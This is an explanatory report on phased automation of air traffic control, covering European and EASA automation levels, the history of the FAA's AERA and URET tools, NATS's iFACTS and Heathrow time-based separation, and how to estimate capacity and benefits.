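# Phased automation of air traffic control: advisory systems, full autonomy and where to stop

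## What controllers do and how their automation is graded

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, in the air and on the runway, while keeping traffic moving. They follow flights on radar screens or through the windows of a tower and tell pilots, mostly by radio, where to fly, how high, and when to take off or land. Computers have helped with this for decades, and researchers have tried for more than fifty years to automate controllers' decisions. But *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), which has a serving London controller among its authors, reports that no system in operation automates those decisions.

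Phased automation moves air traffic control towards full autonomy in steps, and may stop short of it. Software first informs the controller, later recommends instructions, and later still may issue some of them itself. Under full autonomy, software separates traffic without relying on a person to check it or to take over in time. How far a programme should go depends on what controllers do, which changes a good deal between the planning of a flight and its landing.

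### One flight from plan to gate

Hours before an afternoon flight from Madrid to Amsterdam, the airline files a flight plan with the route, cruising level and expected times. Flow managers use such plans to arrange routes and departure times hours or days ahead, so that demand does not exceed capacity. In Europe the Network Manager, a function of the intergovernmental organisation Eurocontrol, compares all the filed plans with the number of flights that each piece of airspace can take in an hour. If too many would arrive in the same place together, it gives some of them a later take-off time, so the Madrid flight may wait at its gate because of congestion over France. In the United States the equivalent job belongs to a national command center, which the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) lists beside the country's hundreds of airport towers and its flight service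 stations. Flow managers work with hourly counts and do not keep individual aircraft apart. Their mistakes usually cause delays or overload a controller downstream.

At Madrid, controllers in the tower take over. One gives the crew a clearance (a controller's instruction or permission to a pilot) to fly the planned route. Another guides the aircraft along the taxiways. A third controls the runway and clears the flight for take-off when the previous aircraft has left enough room. Much of this work is deciding who may occupy a runway or taxiway and for how long, and controllers do a lot of it by looking out of the window.

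Once airborne, the flight passes to controllers who handle the crowded airspace around the airport, where climbing and descending paths cross, and then to an en route centre. The centre's airspace is divided into sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), each controller assigns paths within one sector and is responsible for handing aircraft over safely to the next, while supervisors monitor the wider flow and watch for emergencies. In a typical European sector, two people work together. The planner agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each flight will cross the boundary, and the tactical controller talks to the pilots. Tactical control means separating aircraft minute by minute by issuing clearances, and most arguments about autonomy concern this part of the job.

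The Madrid flight crosses several such sectors. Near Amsterdam, controllers fit it into a landing sequence, usually with software that proposes the order, and bring it down behind the aircraft ahead. The tower clears it to land and guides it to the gate. By then the crew has spoken to perhaps a dozen or more controllers, and nearly every change of frequency also transferred responsibility for the flight. The controllers' tasks differ, but the thinking behind them is similar enough that the National Research Council proposed a single model of controllers' mental work for towers, terminal airspace and en route centres.

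### Separation and conflict

Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. En route, it is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one airliner may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation between two aircraft. Controllers need to act on the prediction because waiting for the distance to shrink would leave it too late.

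To see how the prediction works, suppose the Madrid flight is heading north at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, and another airliner is heading east at the same speed and level. The northbound aircraft is 80 miles from the point where their tracks cross, and the eastbound one is 84 miles from it. After *t* minutes, the square of the distance between them is (80 − 8*t*)² + (84 − 8*t*)². This is smallest when 8*t* = 82, a little over ten minutes from now, when the aircraft will be √8, or about 2.8, miles apart. The minimum separation is 5 miles, so this is a conflict, even though the aircraft are now about 116 miles apart.

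The controller can resolve the conflict in several ways. Slowing the eastbound aircraft by 18 knots would keep the two just over 5 miles apart at their closest, which is legal but uncomfortably tight. Turning it to pass behind the other would give more room, as would moving either aircraft up or down by 1,000 feet, if no other aircraft is there.

The prediction is also less certain than the arithmetic suggests. A wind forecast error that changes one aircraft's ground speed by 10 knots shifts the closest approach by about 1.2 miles. A pair predicted to pass 6 miles apart may come within 5, and a pair predicted to pass 4 miles apart may be fine. Any tool that looks ten minutes ahead must therefore raise some false alarms or detect some real conflicts late, and its designers choose the balance.

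### The tools in ordinary use

A conflict probe checks every pair of flights in and near a sector for predicted conflicts. It uses the forecast wind and each aircraft's position and flight plan to project paths up to about twenty minutes ahead, then flags the pairs whose paths come too close. Many probes also have a "what if" mode, in which the controller enters a possible clearance, such as a climb to the next level, and the software shows whether it would create a new conflict.

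A short-term conflict alert works on a much shorter horizon, around two minutes. It relies mainly on where radar shows the aircraft going now, and it sounds when separation is about to fail or has already failed. This makes it a safety net, while the probe is a planning tool. The 2025 European ATM Master Plan makes the same distinction. Published by SESAR JU, the public-private partnership that coordinates European air traffic research, it covers air traffic management (ATM), which includes both control and flow management. It lists conflict detection under separation management and short-term alerts under safety nets, along with warnings for aircraft that are too low or too near a closed area. Frequent alerts are a sign that earlier planning is going wrong, so the two tools also provide different evidence about how well a sector runs.

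A probe leaves most of the thinking to the controller. For the pair above, it would output two call signs, a time and a distance of 2.8 miles. The controller still has to decide which aircraft to move, whether to turn, slow or climb it, and when to speak. That choice depends on things outside the pair, such as a third flight about to enter the sector, a pilot who has just asked for a smoother level, or an agreement that traffic must reach the next sector at a certain height. The controller may also have already planned to resolve the conflict by descending the eastbound flight in five minutes, but the probe has no access to that plan and keeps flagging the pair. Two competent controllers will often solve the same conflict in different ways, which is one reason why "the right answer" is hard to program.

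Descriptions differ on how much advice on solutions controllers receive today. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* calls the work a manual task and describes tools that identify conflicts and predict paths without suggesting what to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes software that also tells controllers which aircraft should change its path and how. SESAR JU takes a middle position, saying that controllers in Europe in 2025 get "limited support" from tools for detecting and resolving conflicts. These accounts suggest that automated detection is common and advice on resolution is patchy. *Solution space path planning* (2026) attributes the gap to limited acceptance among controllers, noting that few of the many decision-support algorithms developed have reached the operations room.

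### Four functions instead of one ladder

If detecting a conflict and resolving it are separate jobs, then asking how automated a control room is will not get a useful answer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way to split the question, and most later schemes in aviation borrow from it. They distinguished four functions that a designer can automate separately, each to a low or a high degree:

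- **Information acquisition**, the sensing and recording of data. For the crossing pair, radar and the filed flight plans do this.
- **Information analysis**, the working out of what the data mean. The conflict probe belongs here.
- **Decision-making**, the selection of one course of action from several. Someone settles on slowing the eastbound aircraft.
- **Action implementation**, the carrying out of the choice. Someone gives the clearance to the pilot.

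A present-day en route sector scores high on acquisition, fairly high on analysis, and low on decision and action. These separate scores tell a planner more than a single grade would, because automating different stages creates different risks. If software recommends a speed reduction and the controller reads it out over the radio, the controller can be led to accept a poor solution. If the controller works out the speed reduction unaided and software sends it to the cockpit as a text message, a good solution can reach the wrong aircraft. Each upgrade removes one piece of human work, but a trial of one provides little evidence about the safety of the other.

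Another reason to choose automation carefully, according to Parasuraman and colleagues, is that it changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A controller who no longer searches for conflicts spends that time differently and may know the traffic less well.

### The Master Plan's levels

SESAR JU defines five levels of automation for European air traffic management using the same four functions, which it calls perception, analysis, decision and execution. It also names the role that remains for the person at every level except the lowest.

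At level 0 (low automation), software gathers and analyses information. The controller makes every decision and carries it out, though software may help send the instructions.

At Level 1, decision support, the software may also show several possible solutions or a "solution space", a picture of all the manoeuvres that would keep an aircraft clear of others. For the eastbound airliner, this could be a ring of headings with the unsafe ones shaded. The controller, in the role of **enhanced decision-maker**, chooses a solution and acts on it.

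At level 2, resolution support, the software proposes the solution it calculates to be best. The controller becomes a **director**, who accepts the proposal or substitutes another, and the software implements the chosen solution at the appropriate time if it is still safe. The controller now starts from a single recommended solution and no longer has to speak the clearance or enter it by hand.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the software chooses and acts by itself while the controller, now a **supervisor**, watches and can override it. The supervisor also decides which flights or situations the automation handles. Because a flight delegated to the software may conflict with one the controller has kept, someone must decide beforehand which aircraft will move.

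At level 4, confined automation, the software makes all decisions and implements them silently within a predefined scope. The person is a **safeguarder**, called on by the system when it is about to leave that scope. Any human intervention returns operations to level 3.

SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* gives dates for these levels. European air traffic management should operate at level 0 by 2030, with machine learning gradually introduced in flow management, control and airport processes. It should operate at level 2 by 2035, through measures including speech recognition, better flight-path prediction, software that directs a controller's attention, and new team arrangements such as one planner serving two tactical controllers. By 2045 it should reach level 4 for certain phases of flight, with machines exchanging most routine messages and voice no longer the main channel.

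In 2025 controllers still gave most clearances by voice. En route they could send simple ones by data link, a text channel to the cockpit, but pilots could not load those messages directly into the aircraft's systems. From that starting point, the middle date looks demanding. Reaching level 2 across a continent in ten years would require a big change in equipment on the ground and in the air, besides any progress in algorithms. The roadmap also sets no year for Europe as a whole to reach level 1 or level 3, and includes them only as steps to higher levels. At level 3 a person still watches software that makes its own decisions, so rushing to level 4 would cut short the period in which Europe could learn most about whether to go there.

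### How the levels map to the regulator's

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, has a scale of its own. Its Concept Paper on machine learning, in the second issue of March 2024, sorts systems by the functions given to software and by the authority left to the person. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The levels are as follows:

- **1A**: the software supports the acquisition and analysis of information.
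- **1B**: it supports decision-making, and the person selects the action.
- **2A**: it can carry out actions automatically under the person's direction, and the person can cross-check every decision and step in on any action.
- **2B**: it takes some decisions in relative independence, while the person shares its picture of the situation and can still intervene in every action.
- **3A**: it decides and acts, and the person can override it when an alert shows that safety requires it.
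- **3B**: it decides and acts with no person involved in the operation.

SESAR JU matches each of its levels to one of these. The table adds three plainer terms. An advisory system informs or recommends, while a person decides and issues every instruction. Delegated automation decides and acts for the flights or situations assigned to it, while a person supervises and can override it. Full autonomy has the meaning given at the start.

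| Master Plan level | What the software does | Role of the person | EASA AI level | Authority of the person | Plain term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | Gathers and analyses information | Decides and acts (no named role) | 1A | Full | Advisory |
| 1, decision support | Offers options or a solution space | Enhanced decision-maker | 1B | Full | Advisory |
| 2, resolution support | Proposes one solution and carries out what the person approves | Director | 2A | Full | On the border: a person decides, software issues |
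| 3, conditional automation | Chooses and acts | Supervisor | 2B | Partial | Delegated |
| 4, confined automation | Chooses and acts silently within a set scope | Safeguarder | 3A | Limited, upon alerting | Delegated, at its outer edge |
| No equivalent | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | 3B | Not applicable | Full autonomy |

The two scales measure slightly different things. Under the 2024 paper, only systems that contain machine learning receive an EASA AI level. SESAR JU expects high automation of simple tasks without any AI, so a conventional program could be at Master Plan level 3 and have no EASA AI level. A system's Master Plan level can also change during a shift, such as when it drops back from 4 to 3. Its EASA level stays fixed and reflects the most the system can do, so software that runs alone at three in the morning and only makes proposals at the evening peak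 is 3A all day.

Levels 1B and 2A can be hard to tell apart. EASA states that at 1B the person alone implements the chosen action, but a note adds that some automatic implementation may occur at level 1 without affecting the classification. EASA also places automatic implementation of a choice the person has made under 2A. A supplier could therefore describe a tool that sends approved clearances as either 1B or 2A. EASA's rule is to assume the higher level in case of doubt.

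EASA (2026) now describes a Level 0 for software that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision. This differs from the Master Plan's level 0, which covers software whose output controllers look at all day. EASA has also changed its definition of 3B, the top level. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defined it by a person's inability to override the software, for instance after losing the link to a drone, whereas the 2024 paper defines it by the absence of a person. EASA did not consult on detailed guidance for either part of level 3 until June 2026, when it released the draft third issue (EASA, 2026).

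### Why the safeguarder still counts

Level 4, the top of the Master Plan, still relies on a human, though it is easy to misread as full autonomy. SESAR JU itself writes that at this level the system "operates fully autonomously under the supervision of the human", but the need for supervision qualifies the claim of full autonomy. At level 3, the system depends on a person both to notice bad decisions and to take over when things get difficult. Level 4 removes the routine checking, because the software acts silently while conditions stay inside its scope. When it reaches the limits of that scope, it alerts a human to take over.

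That request helps only if three conditions are met. The software has to recognise early enough that it is near its limits. Somebody at the desk has to have the skill to control the traffic and know where it is. And the traffic must not exceed the fallback capacity, the amount that people can handle safely after the automation fails. In the crossing example, the controller had about ten minutes to act and had been watching the sector all along. A safeguarder who hears the alert two minutes before the crossing has to find the pair, understand the conflict and reach a pilot while the aircraft close at more than 11 miles a minute. The definition of level 4 does not specify a warning time, so a programme aiming at that level must set one and show that its people can respond safely within it.

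Full autonomy would remove this last dependence, but the Master Plan has no level or date for it. In 2023, EASA expected advanced automation to arrive in steps between 2035 and 2050, and autonomy most probably after 2050. It based the later date on the AI of the time, so the date is weak evidence of what software can do now. It may still be a fair estimate for aviation, where progress depends in large part on new equipment, approvals and training.

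### Three decisions for a phased programme

Anyone planning to automate air traffic control must first specify the function, the kind of control and the operating envelope, meaning the traffic, weather, equipment and airspace conditions within which the function may run. "Conflict resolution" alone is too vague. Sending approved speed changes to cruising aircraft in a quiet upper sector is specific enough to test, and so is predicting congestion the day before, but the results of one do not carry over to the other. Even complete success for SMART, the planning tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration began rolling out in 2026, would not show that software can separate two aircraft.

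Each function then needs a stopping point, a level of automation that the programme will not exceed, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Functions in the same control room can have different stopping points, perhaps level 4 for routine handover messages and level 1 for traffic around a thunderstorm. A programme without stopping points tends to aim for the highest level on the chart and to treat a system that works well at level 2 as unfinished.

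A phase gate is a condition, set in advance, that must be met before the next phase begins. It has to test whatever the next phase will newly depend on. Good results at level 1 show that controllers choose well when they can see the options. At level 3 the software chooses, so the gate before level 3 must require a record of the software's own choices on real traffic, made while controllers were still issuing every clearance themselves.

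## Measuring what advisory tools have delivered

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) drew up a phased programme of this kind, called Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), more than forty years ago. It planned to add software to its en route centres in six steps, from a conflict probe to a system that would control routine traffic by itself. A version of the conflict probe survived, but no centre had a production version until the end of 2001. The probe left every decision with the controller, so its record is good evidence of what advice alone can deliver.

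### The plan for AERA

Lipps and Swedish (1983), in *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages*, described what each step would add.

| Package | What the software would do | What would remain for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Predict flight paths, flag conflicts with other aircraft, closed airspace or terrain, and estimate sector workload | Finding and issuing every solution |
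| 1.02 | Check paths against moving weather, look further ahead, check arrival timings for conflicts, and give reminders of planned height changes | The same |
| 2.01 | Suggest a general manoeuvre for a particular aircraft | Filling in the details and issuing the clearance |
| 2.02 | Offer several complete solutions and send the chosen one by data link | Choosing and approving |
| 2.03 | Show a single solution and, once accepted, send it automatically | Accepting it, with a last chance to veto |
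| 3 | Plan and resolve routine traffic by itself | Special situations |

These steps resemble the Master Plan's levels, with package 1.01 at about level 0, package 2.03 near level 2 and AERA 3 at level 3 or above. Lipps and Swedish expected the most extensive automation to bring the largest benefits, but they recommended introducing it in stages because moving too quickly could cause problems with safety, training and acceptance by controllers. They also warned that full automation "may never be completely achieved".

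### The collapse of the Advanced Automation System

AERA needed new computers, which the FAA meant to get from the Advanced Automation System, a project to replace the hardware and software in its en route centres, terminal facilities and towers. According to *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the FAA expected in 1988 to spend $4.8 billion on the project. By 1994 the estimate had reached as much as $7 billion, and key parts were up to eight years late. The FAA then broke up the project. It had spent about $2.6 billion, and the auditors counted about $1.5 billion of that as lost.

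The contractors completed only the simplest of the project's five segments, the one that connected en route centres to radars and other outside systems. The FAA terminated the last segment, which included AERA.

The project failed mainly because of how it was specified, designed and managed, not because of air traffic. The FAA demanded that key systems work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year, and IBM tried to meet this with a very complicated design. By 1994, each line of code in the main workstation segment had needed rewriting once on average. The FAA also failed to settle its requirements and tried to do research, development and production at the same time. The failure is strong evidence about how to buy large systems, but the project ended before anyone could try AERA 3 on live traffic, so it provides almost no evidence about automated control.

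Nelson (2024) worked on the project's cost-benefit analysis at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the FAA, and recalls in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* that Congress cancelled the project despite a favourable result. Former colleagues still disagree about what went wrong. In *Back To The Future*, written for the international federation of controllers' associations, Domogala drew a lesson about staffing from Nelson's memoir. The plan was to merge about 180 terminal facilities into 23 or so centres and save on controllers. But pay was higher at busier sites, and the FAA would have had to keep some large facilities staffed as backups, a cost the early savings estimates had left out.

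### URET and the miles it saved

In January 1995 the FAA asked MITRE to build a conflict probe. MITRE started from its AERA prototype and built the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), which had the usual 20-minute look-ahead and "what if" mode. From July 1999 controllers could send a tested route change to the centre's main computer with a click. These functions made up most of package 1.01, but URET did not propose solutions to conflicts.

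MITRE installed prototypes of URET at Indianapolis in 1996 and Memphis in 1997. Kansas City switched on the first production version in December 2001. Jensen (2002) reported in *URET* that the FAA planned to evaluate the tool at seven centres before installing it at the other thirteen.

The FAA measured the benefit mainly in miles saved, by comparing the distance left to the destination before and after each route change a controller made. It used these figures in the business case it sent to the White House budget office, according to slides from a NEXTOR (2004) workshop on aviation research. Walker (2004) gives the resulting estimate in *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites*. In June 2004, controllers at ten centres made about 13,400 more flight plan changes a day than in the year before URET arrived. At 4.5 nautical miles saved per change, this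 is about 60,000 miles a day, or 21.6 million a year. MITRE had forecast 13.1 million for those centres, so the savings appeared to exceed the forecast by about 65%.

However, this total is the number of changes multiplied by an average saving, not a measurement of actual flights. It assumes that each extra change saved as much as the typical one, and that no later controller lengthened the route again. The FAA's other measures, which Bolic and Hansen (2002) collected for the two prototype centres in *Assessing URET Benefits for Airspace Users*, were less encouraging. Between May 1999 and May 2000, the extra distance flown inside each centre rose slightly, though straighter flying should have reduced it. It went from just under to just over 4 miles per aircraft at Memphis and from 5.5 to 5.8 at Indianapolis. Whole routes between selected cities became a little shorter, but at Indianapolis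 the change could easily have been due to chance.

### What a control group changes

Bolic and Hansen, at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to estimate what would have happened without URET. They took 539 routes on which at least half the flights crossed the Indianapolis or Memphis centres, and 859 routes that avoided both. For each group, they compared February to July 1999, before URET was in full use, with the same months of 2000. They measured time from scheduled departure to landing, to include waiting at the gate.

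Flights through URET airspace took 1.1 minutes longer in 2000 than before, while flights elsewhere took 1.7 minutes longer. This is a relative gain of about 0.6 minutes per flight for the URET routes, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. A before-and-after comparison of the URET flights alone would have made the tool look harmful. Time in the air rose by a quarter of a minute in both groups, so the URET routes showed no gain on that measure.

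Bolic and Hansen then modelled individual flights, allowing for distance, direction and airports. This time they estimated a saving of 0.5 to 3.3 minutes per flight, depending on the month. Most of it was again on the ground, with perhaps 15 to 30 seconds in the air. They suggested that controllers with a better view of incoming traffic had less need to demand wide gaps between arriving flights, a restriction that can spread back until aircraft wait at their gates. If so, the FAA's mileage figures missed the main benefit. The explanation is plausible, but Bolic and Hansen did not measure the restrictions.

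There are other reasons for caution. Bad weather over one region could outweigh the effect on any given day, and traffic at Indianapolis fell by about 4% between the two periods. The two methods also give conflicting results for June, the month with the largest estimated saving. In the comparison of routes, flights elsewhere took 3.2 minutes longer in June 2000 than a year earlier, while in the model of individual flights they took 1.3 minutes less. July is a rough check that supports the result. The link to the main computer was already running for most of July 1999, so little changed between the two Julys, and the estimated saving was the smallest of any month. I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

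### Whether controllers used the probe

A tool's measured gain may come from a function other than the one it is named for. MITRE staff visited the centres in 2003 and 2004 to watch URET in use. The first production centres took 8 to 23 months to bring it into most or all of their sectors. The next four took only four or five months, helped by better training and a clear requirement to use it. On paper, the centres had adopted it almost completely.

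Controllers had mainly adopted an electronic list of flights, which replaced paper strips, and a quick way of entering new routes. Walker found that many did not look at the conflict warnings systematically. Some thought that 20 minutes was too far ahead, and the list did not show which other aircraft was involved. An unknown but probably large part of the benefit credited to a conflict probe therefore came from better record-keeping and less typing, so URET's results do not prove that controllers act on automated warnings.

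### iFACTS and the missing baseline

The British air traffic company NATS introduced a similar set of tools, iFACTS, at its Swanwick centre at the end of 2011. iFACTS looks up to 18 minutes ahead and also warns controllers when an aircraft strays from its clearance. NATS reported that it increased airspace capacity by an average of 15% in 2012, and by up to 40% in some sectors, without extra operational staff or redesigned routes. NATS also said the tools played a major part in cutting the delay the company caused to 1.4 seconds per flight, the lowest since records began in the mid-1990s.

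NATS gave no baseline or method for these figures. If the 15% is a rise in the hourly limit on flights in a sector, it helps only when demand reaches that limit. Delays also depend on traffic, weather and staffing, and NATS did not estimate what they would have been without iFACTS. FlightGlobal noted that Swanwick was to switch from paper to electronic strips along with the new tools, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate here too.

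Providers can avoid much of this trouble when they plan a rollout. If half the sectors receive a tool six months before the rest, the later half serve as a control group at little extra cost. The provider should also record traffic, staffing and actual use of each function, starting well before the tool is first switched on.

### Landing by time at Heathrow

Software has also helped with landing queues. Arrival metering gives each flight a time to reach a point near the airport, so that aircraft don't all arrive at once. Time-based separation is used for the last few miles before landing, where each aircraft must stay far enough behind the one ahead to avoid its wake, the turbulent air trailing from its wings.

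Controllers have traditionally measured the gap between arriving aircraft in miles, which wastes runway time in a strong headwind. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers 4 miles in 103 seconds, but against a 35-knot headwind it needs 137 seconds. NATS's *World first ‘Time Based Separation’ goes live at Heathrow* gives the normal rate as about 40 landings an hour, falling to 32 on windy days. Because wind disperses wakes, aircraft can safely fly closer together on those days. Since March 2015, NATS's software has calculated the gap from live wind data and shown it on the display of the controller, who still gives the instructions. The software recovers only part of the lost time. Shand's *Time Based Separation* reports that one heavy aircraft may follow another 8% closer in a 35-knot wind.

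NATS expected time-based separation to halve headwind delays. International Airport Review's *Time based separation increases capacity by 1.4 landings at Heathrow* (2018) puts the reduction at 62%, or more than 90,000 minutes a year. After a year, Shand, a NATS manager, reported 1.2 extra landings an hour in all winds and 2.9 in strong winds. By 2018 the figures for the original system had fallen to 0.8 and 2.6, with no explanation of the change, but NATS's *The history of Time Based Separation (TBS)* (2025) still uses 2.9 for strong winds.

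In an early comparison, NATS matched 30 March 2015, a day with a 35-knot headwind, with a similar day four weeks earlier, before it introduced time-based separation at Heathrow. *Time Based Separation Pays London Heathrow* (AINonline, 2015) reported that controllers landed two more aircraft an hour on the later day and delays halved, even though 24 more arrivals were scheduled. Matching the days was sensible because it removes much of the effect of wind, but a single pair can differ in many other ways, so dozens of pairs would provide much stronger evidence.

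Even so, this is probably the best-supported gain in landing capacity among these tools. The gain is largest in strong wind, as expected from the physics, and Heathrow's cap on flights makes a large change in traffic an unlikely explanation. The main weaknesses are that the figures come from NATS itself and that nobody has published figures for a comparison airport alongside them. Pilots may also have contributed, since Shand reports that compliance with approach speeds improved by 20% after the tool's introduction.

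Later claims are less rigorous. In December 2024 NATS added Pairwise, which sets the gap for each combination of aircraft types. NATS compared its first six months with the same period a year earlier and found that average arrival delay had fallen by almost 20%, though it accepted that many factors affect performance. In NATS's *Pairwise Separation*, a Heathrow manager says arrivals performance was around 80% better in 2025 than in 2024, with Pairwise one of the biggest contributors. Without a defined measure or a control group, nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from Pairwise.

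### From minutes per flight to a yearly total

Small savings per flight can produce huge totals if a planner multiplies them by every flight. The calculation needs at least three terms:

yearly minutes saved = flights per year × share of flights affected × minutes saved per affected flight

Heathrow's cap is 480,000 take-offs and landings a year, or about 240,000 arrivals. Suppose a tool saves 3 minutes per arrival, but only in strong wind, which affects one arrival in eight. Suppose also that delays at a similar airport without the tool fell by 1 minute on the same days, and that controllers used the tool for three quarters of the affected flights. Each row of the table adds one correction to the row above. The last column uses the figure of €100 per minute of extra flight time from NATS's *Celebrating 10 years of Time-Based Separation, delivering environmental and operational benefits*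 (2025).

| Assumption | Arrivals | Minutes saved each | Yearly minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every arrival benefits | 240,000 | 3 | 720,000 | €72 million |
| Only one in eight is affected | 30,000 | 3 | 90,000 | €9 million |
| One minute would have gone anyway | 30,000 | 2 | 60,000 | €6 million |
| Controllers use it for three quarters | 22,500 | 2 | 45,000 | €4.5 million |

The 3 minutes and the three corrections are invented, though the second row happens to match the yearly saving reported for the real system. Averaged over all arrivals, 90,000 minutes is 22.5 seconds per flight. The savings from URET's route changes are also small when averaged this way. Bolic and Hansen calculated that the miles saved at Indianapolis came to 7 seconds per flight in May 2000 and 5 seconds in June.

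The price per minute also needs checking, because an aircraft burns far more fuel in a holding pattern than at the gate with its engines off. Most of URET's estimated savings were at the gate, so €100 a minute would overvalue them.

### Fuel, staffing and safety

Fuel savings are likely wherever aircraft spend less time in the air, but the amounts are uncertain. Shand estimated that reduced holding at Heathrow saved just over 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first year. In 2025, NATS's anniversary statement put the saving at more than 300,000 tonnes over ten years, while its Pairwise announcement put it at more than 45,000 tonnes a year. New functions and changes in traffic may explain some of the gap, but with a range this wide, any single figure is a poor basis for a budget. Estimates of the financial saving also differ. NATS reports 1.5 million fewer minutes of holding, which would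 be worth €150 million at €100 a minute, but it puts the airlines' saving at €184 million.

Bolic and Hansen found little evidence in earlier research that URET let controllers handle more traffic. Walker did notice an unexpected increase in the time centres ran sectors with one controller instead of two. This saves staff time if it lasts. But URET's designers had intended the planning controller to deal with its warnings, and a controller working alone had less attention to spare for them. The staffing change may therefore have reduced URET's safety benefit.

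Safety is the hardest effect to measure, because losses of separation are rare. A centre with 20 in one year and 16 in the next may have improved or may have been lucky. MITRE instead ran URET on data from 37 past errors at Indianapolis and Memphis. Where the data were reliable, URET would have given an average of seven minutes' warning, against about two from the existing short-term alert. This is good evidence that URET could have helped, but it doesn't show whether controllers would have looked at the warnings. The FAA also reviewed errors after deployment and found none in which URET or related tools were the main cause. At Heathrow, NATS reported no increase in wake encounters or abandoned landings. These records suggest that the tools did no obvious harm, but none shows a fall in losses of separation.

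### Unused tools and unproven promises

All these figures come from tools that entered service. *Solution space path planning* reported that controllers' limited acceptance has kept most decision-support algorithms out of operations, so a planner who averages the published successes will expect too much from the next tool. The paper does cite LORD, a solution-space display that the Maastricht centre introduced in 2024 to help controllers resolve conflicts. But controllers can accept a tool while rejecting its central function, as many did with URET's warnings. Operational totals cannot separate the effect of advice on controllers' performance from their reasons for rejecting it, so both need evidence from experiments.

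It is reasonable to expect an advisory tool to shorten delays when it addresses a known bottleneck, and extra runway capacity is credible where the mechanism is as clear as Heathrow's. Large total fuel savings, general increases in sector capacity and fewer losses of separation are unproven until someone measures them against a proper baseline. URET's projected national saving of $230 million a year, which Walker calculated before half of the centres had the tool, is also unproven. There is even less evidence for newer products. In CANSO's *Automate to illuminate*, Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of the Austrian provider Austro Control describes tools for forecasting complexity and supporting decisions as still in shadow trials and early operations at a few providers.

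## Estimating the benefits that advice alone cannot reach

URET, iFACTS and Heathrow's spacing tool all left controllers to issue every instruction, so the controller's time still limits how much traffic a sector can take. A controller can speak to only one pilot at a time and needs a few seconds to understand a proposal before approving it. Suppose the controller only had to approve three clearances per flight, at 15 seconds each, and software did everything else. Each flight would still take 45 seconds of the controller's time, so a controller with 42 minutes an hour for such tasks could handle at most 56 flights an hour. Better algorithms would raise that figure only if they led to fewer or quicker approvals.

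### Turning task times into capacity

The simplest estimate of a sector's capacity divides the time a controller has by the time each aircraft needs:

aircraft per hour = available working time ÷ controller time per aircraft

Eurocontrol uses a detailed version of this, called CAPAN. A simulator flies a day's traffic through the sector, and each event, such as a first radio call or a conflict, adds a set number of seconds to a controller's task time. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* defines the sector as full when these tasks take up 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes. The other 18 minutes are for recovery and for work the simulator cannot tie to an event, such as general radar monitoring.

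The 42-minute threshold is specific to this method and is not a fixed limit on human attention. Eurocontrol settled on it by adjusting the simulator's rules alongside several real-time simulations. ICAO's *Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport and Airspace Capacity*, a draft from the United Nations' aviation agency, describes an American model with a threshold of 90%. That model counts scanning as a task with its own time, which may explain why its threshold leaves less time in reserve. A planner should therefore not combine one method's threshold with another's task times. A tool that gives the controller more to watch could also make the 42-minute threshold too high, since the extra watching would have to fit into the remaining 18 minutes of the hour.

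Suppose each aircraft in a sector needs 84 seconds of the controller's time: 21 for planning how to resolve conflicts, 30 for routine messages and 33 for everything else. These shares are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Change | Seconds per aircraft | Aircraft per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 30 |
| Advice halves conflict planning | 73.5 | 34.3 |
| The same advice, with 5 seconds to check it | 78.5 | 32.1 |
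| Software takes over conflict planning, with no checking | 63 | 40 |
| Software handles half the routine messages, with no advice | 69 | 36.5 |
| Advice with checking, plus half the routine messages | 63.5 | 39.7 |
| Software takes over conflict planning and half the routine messages | 48 | 52.5 |

Halving the planning time adds about four aircraft an hour, and five seconds of checking removes half that gain. If checking took 10.5 seconds, the advice would add nothing. Checking could realistically take that long. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that checking a computer's solution may take a controller as long as finding one, or longer. They did not measure this, so anyone testing an advisory tool should time the checking.

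Combining advice to controllers with automatic sending of routine messages achieves almost the same capacity as software that plans every solution without a person checking it. Sending routine messages without approval also delegates a function to software, but a much simpler one than resolving conflicts. A programme could therefore get much of the benefit while people still decide how to separate aircraft.

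### Better estimates of task times

*Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) gives standard times that can replace the assumed ones: 43 seconds of routine work per flight, 15 for each climb or descent, 70 for a crossing conflict, and 10 for a conflict between aircraft on the same or opposite tracks. These times are better than invented shares, but they are averages for a few representative control centres, built up from the task times in a simulator rather than measured by timing controllers at work.

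Flynn and colleagues also list CAPAN capacities for 14 sectors at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre, ranging from 36 to 52 flights an hour. Dividing 42 minutes by those figures gives 48 to 70 seconds per flight, less than the 84 seconds assumed above. A sector that handles 45 flights an hour has 56 seconds for each. If routine work takes 43 of those seconds, only 13 remain for level changes and conflicts. Software that removed all 13 would raise capacity to about 59 flights an hour, but so would software that cut 13 seconds from the routine work, which is probably easier to automate.

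The traffic in that study dates from July 2001, and Flynn and colleagues found that the standard times did not fit every sector, so a provider needs its own figures before it spends money. Even so, the study's figures suggest looking at routine work first.

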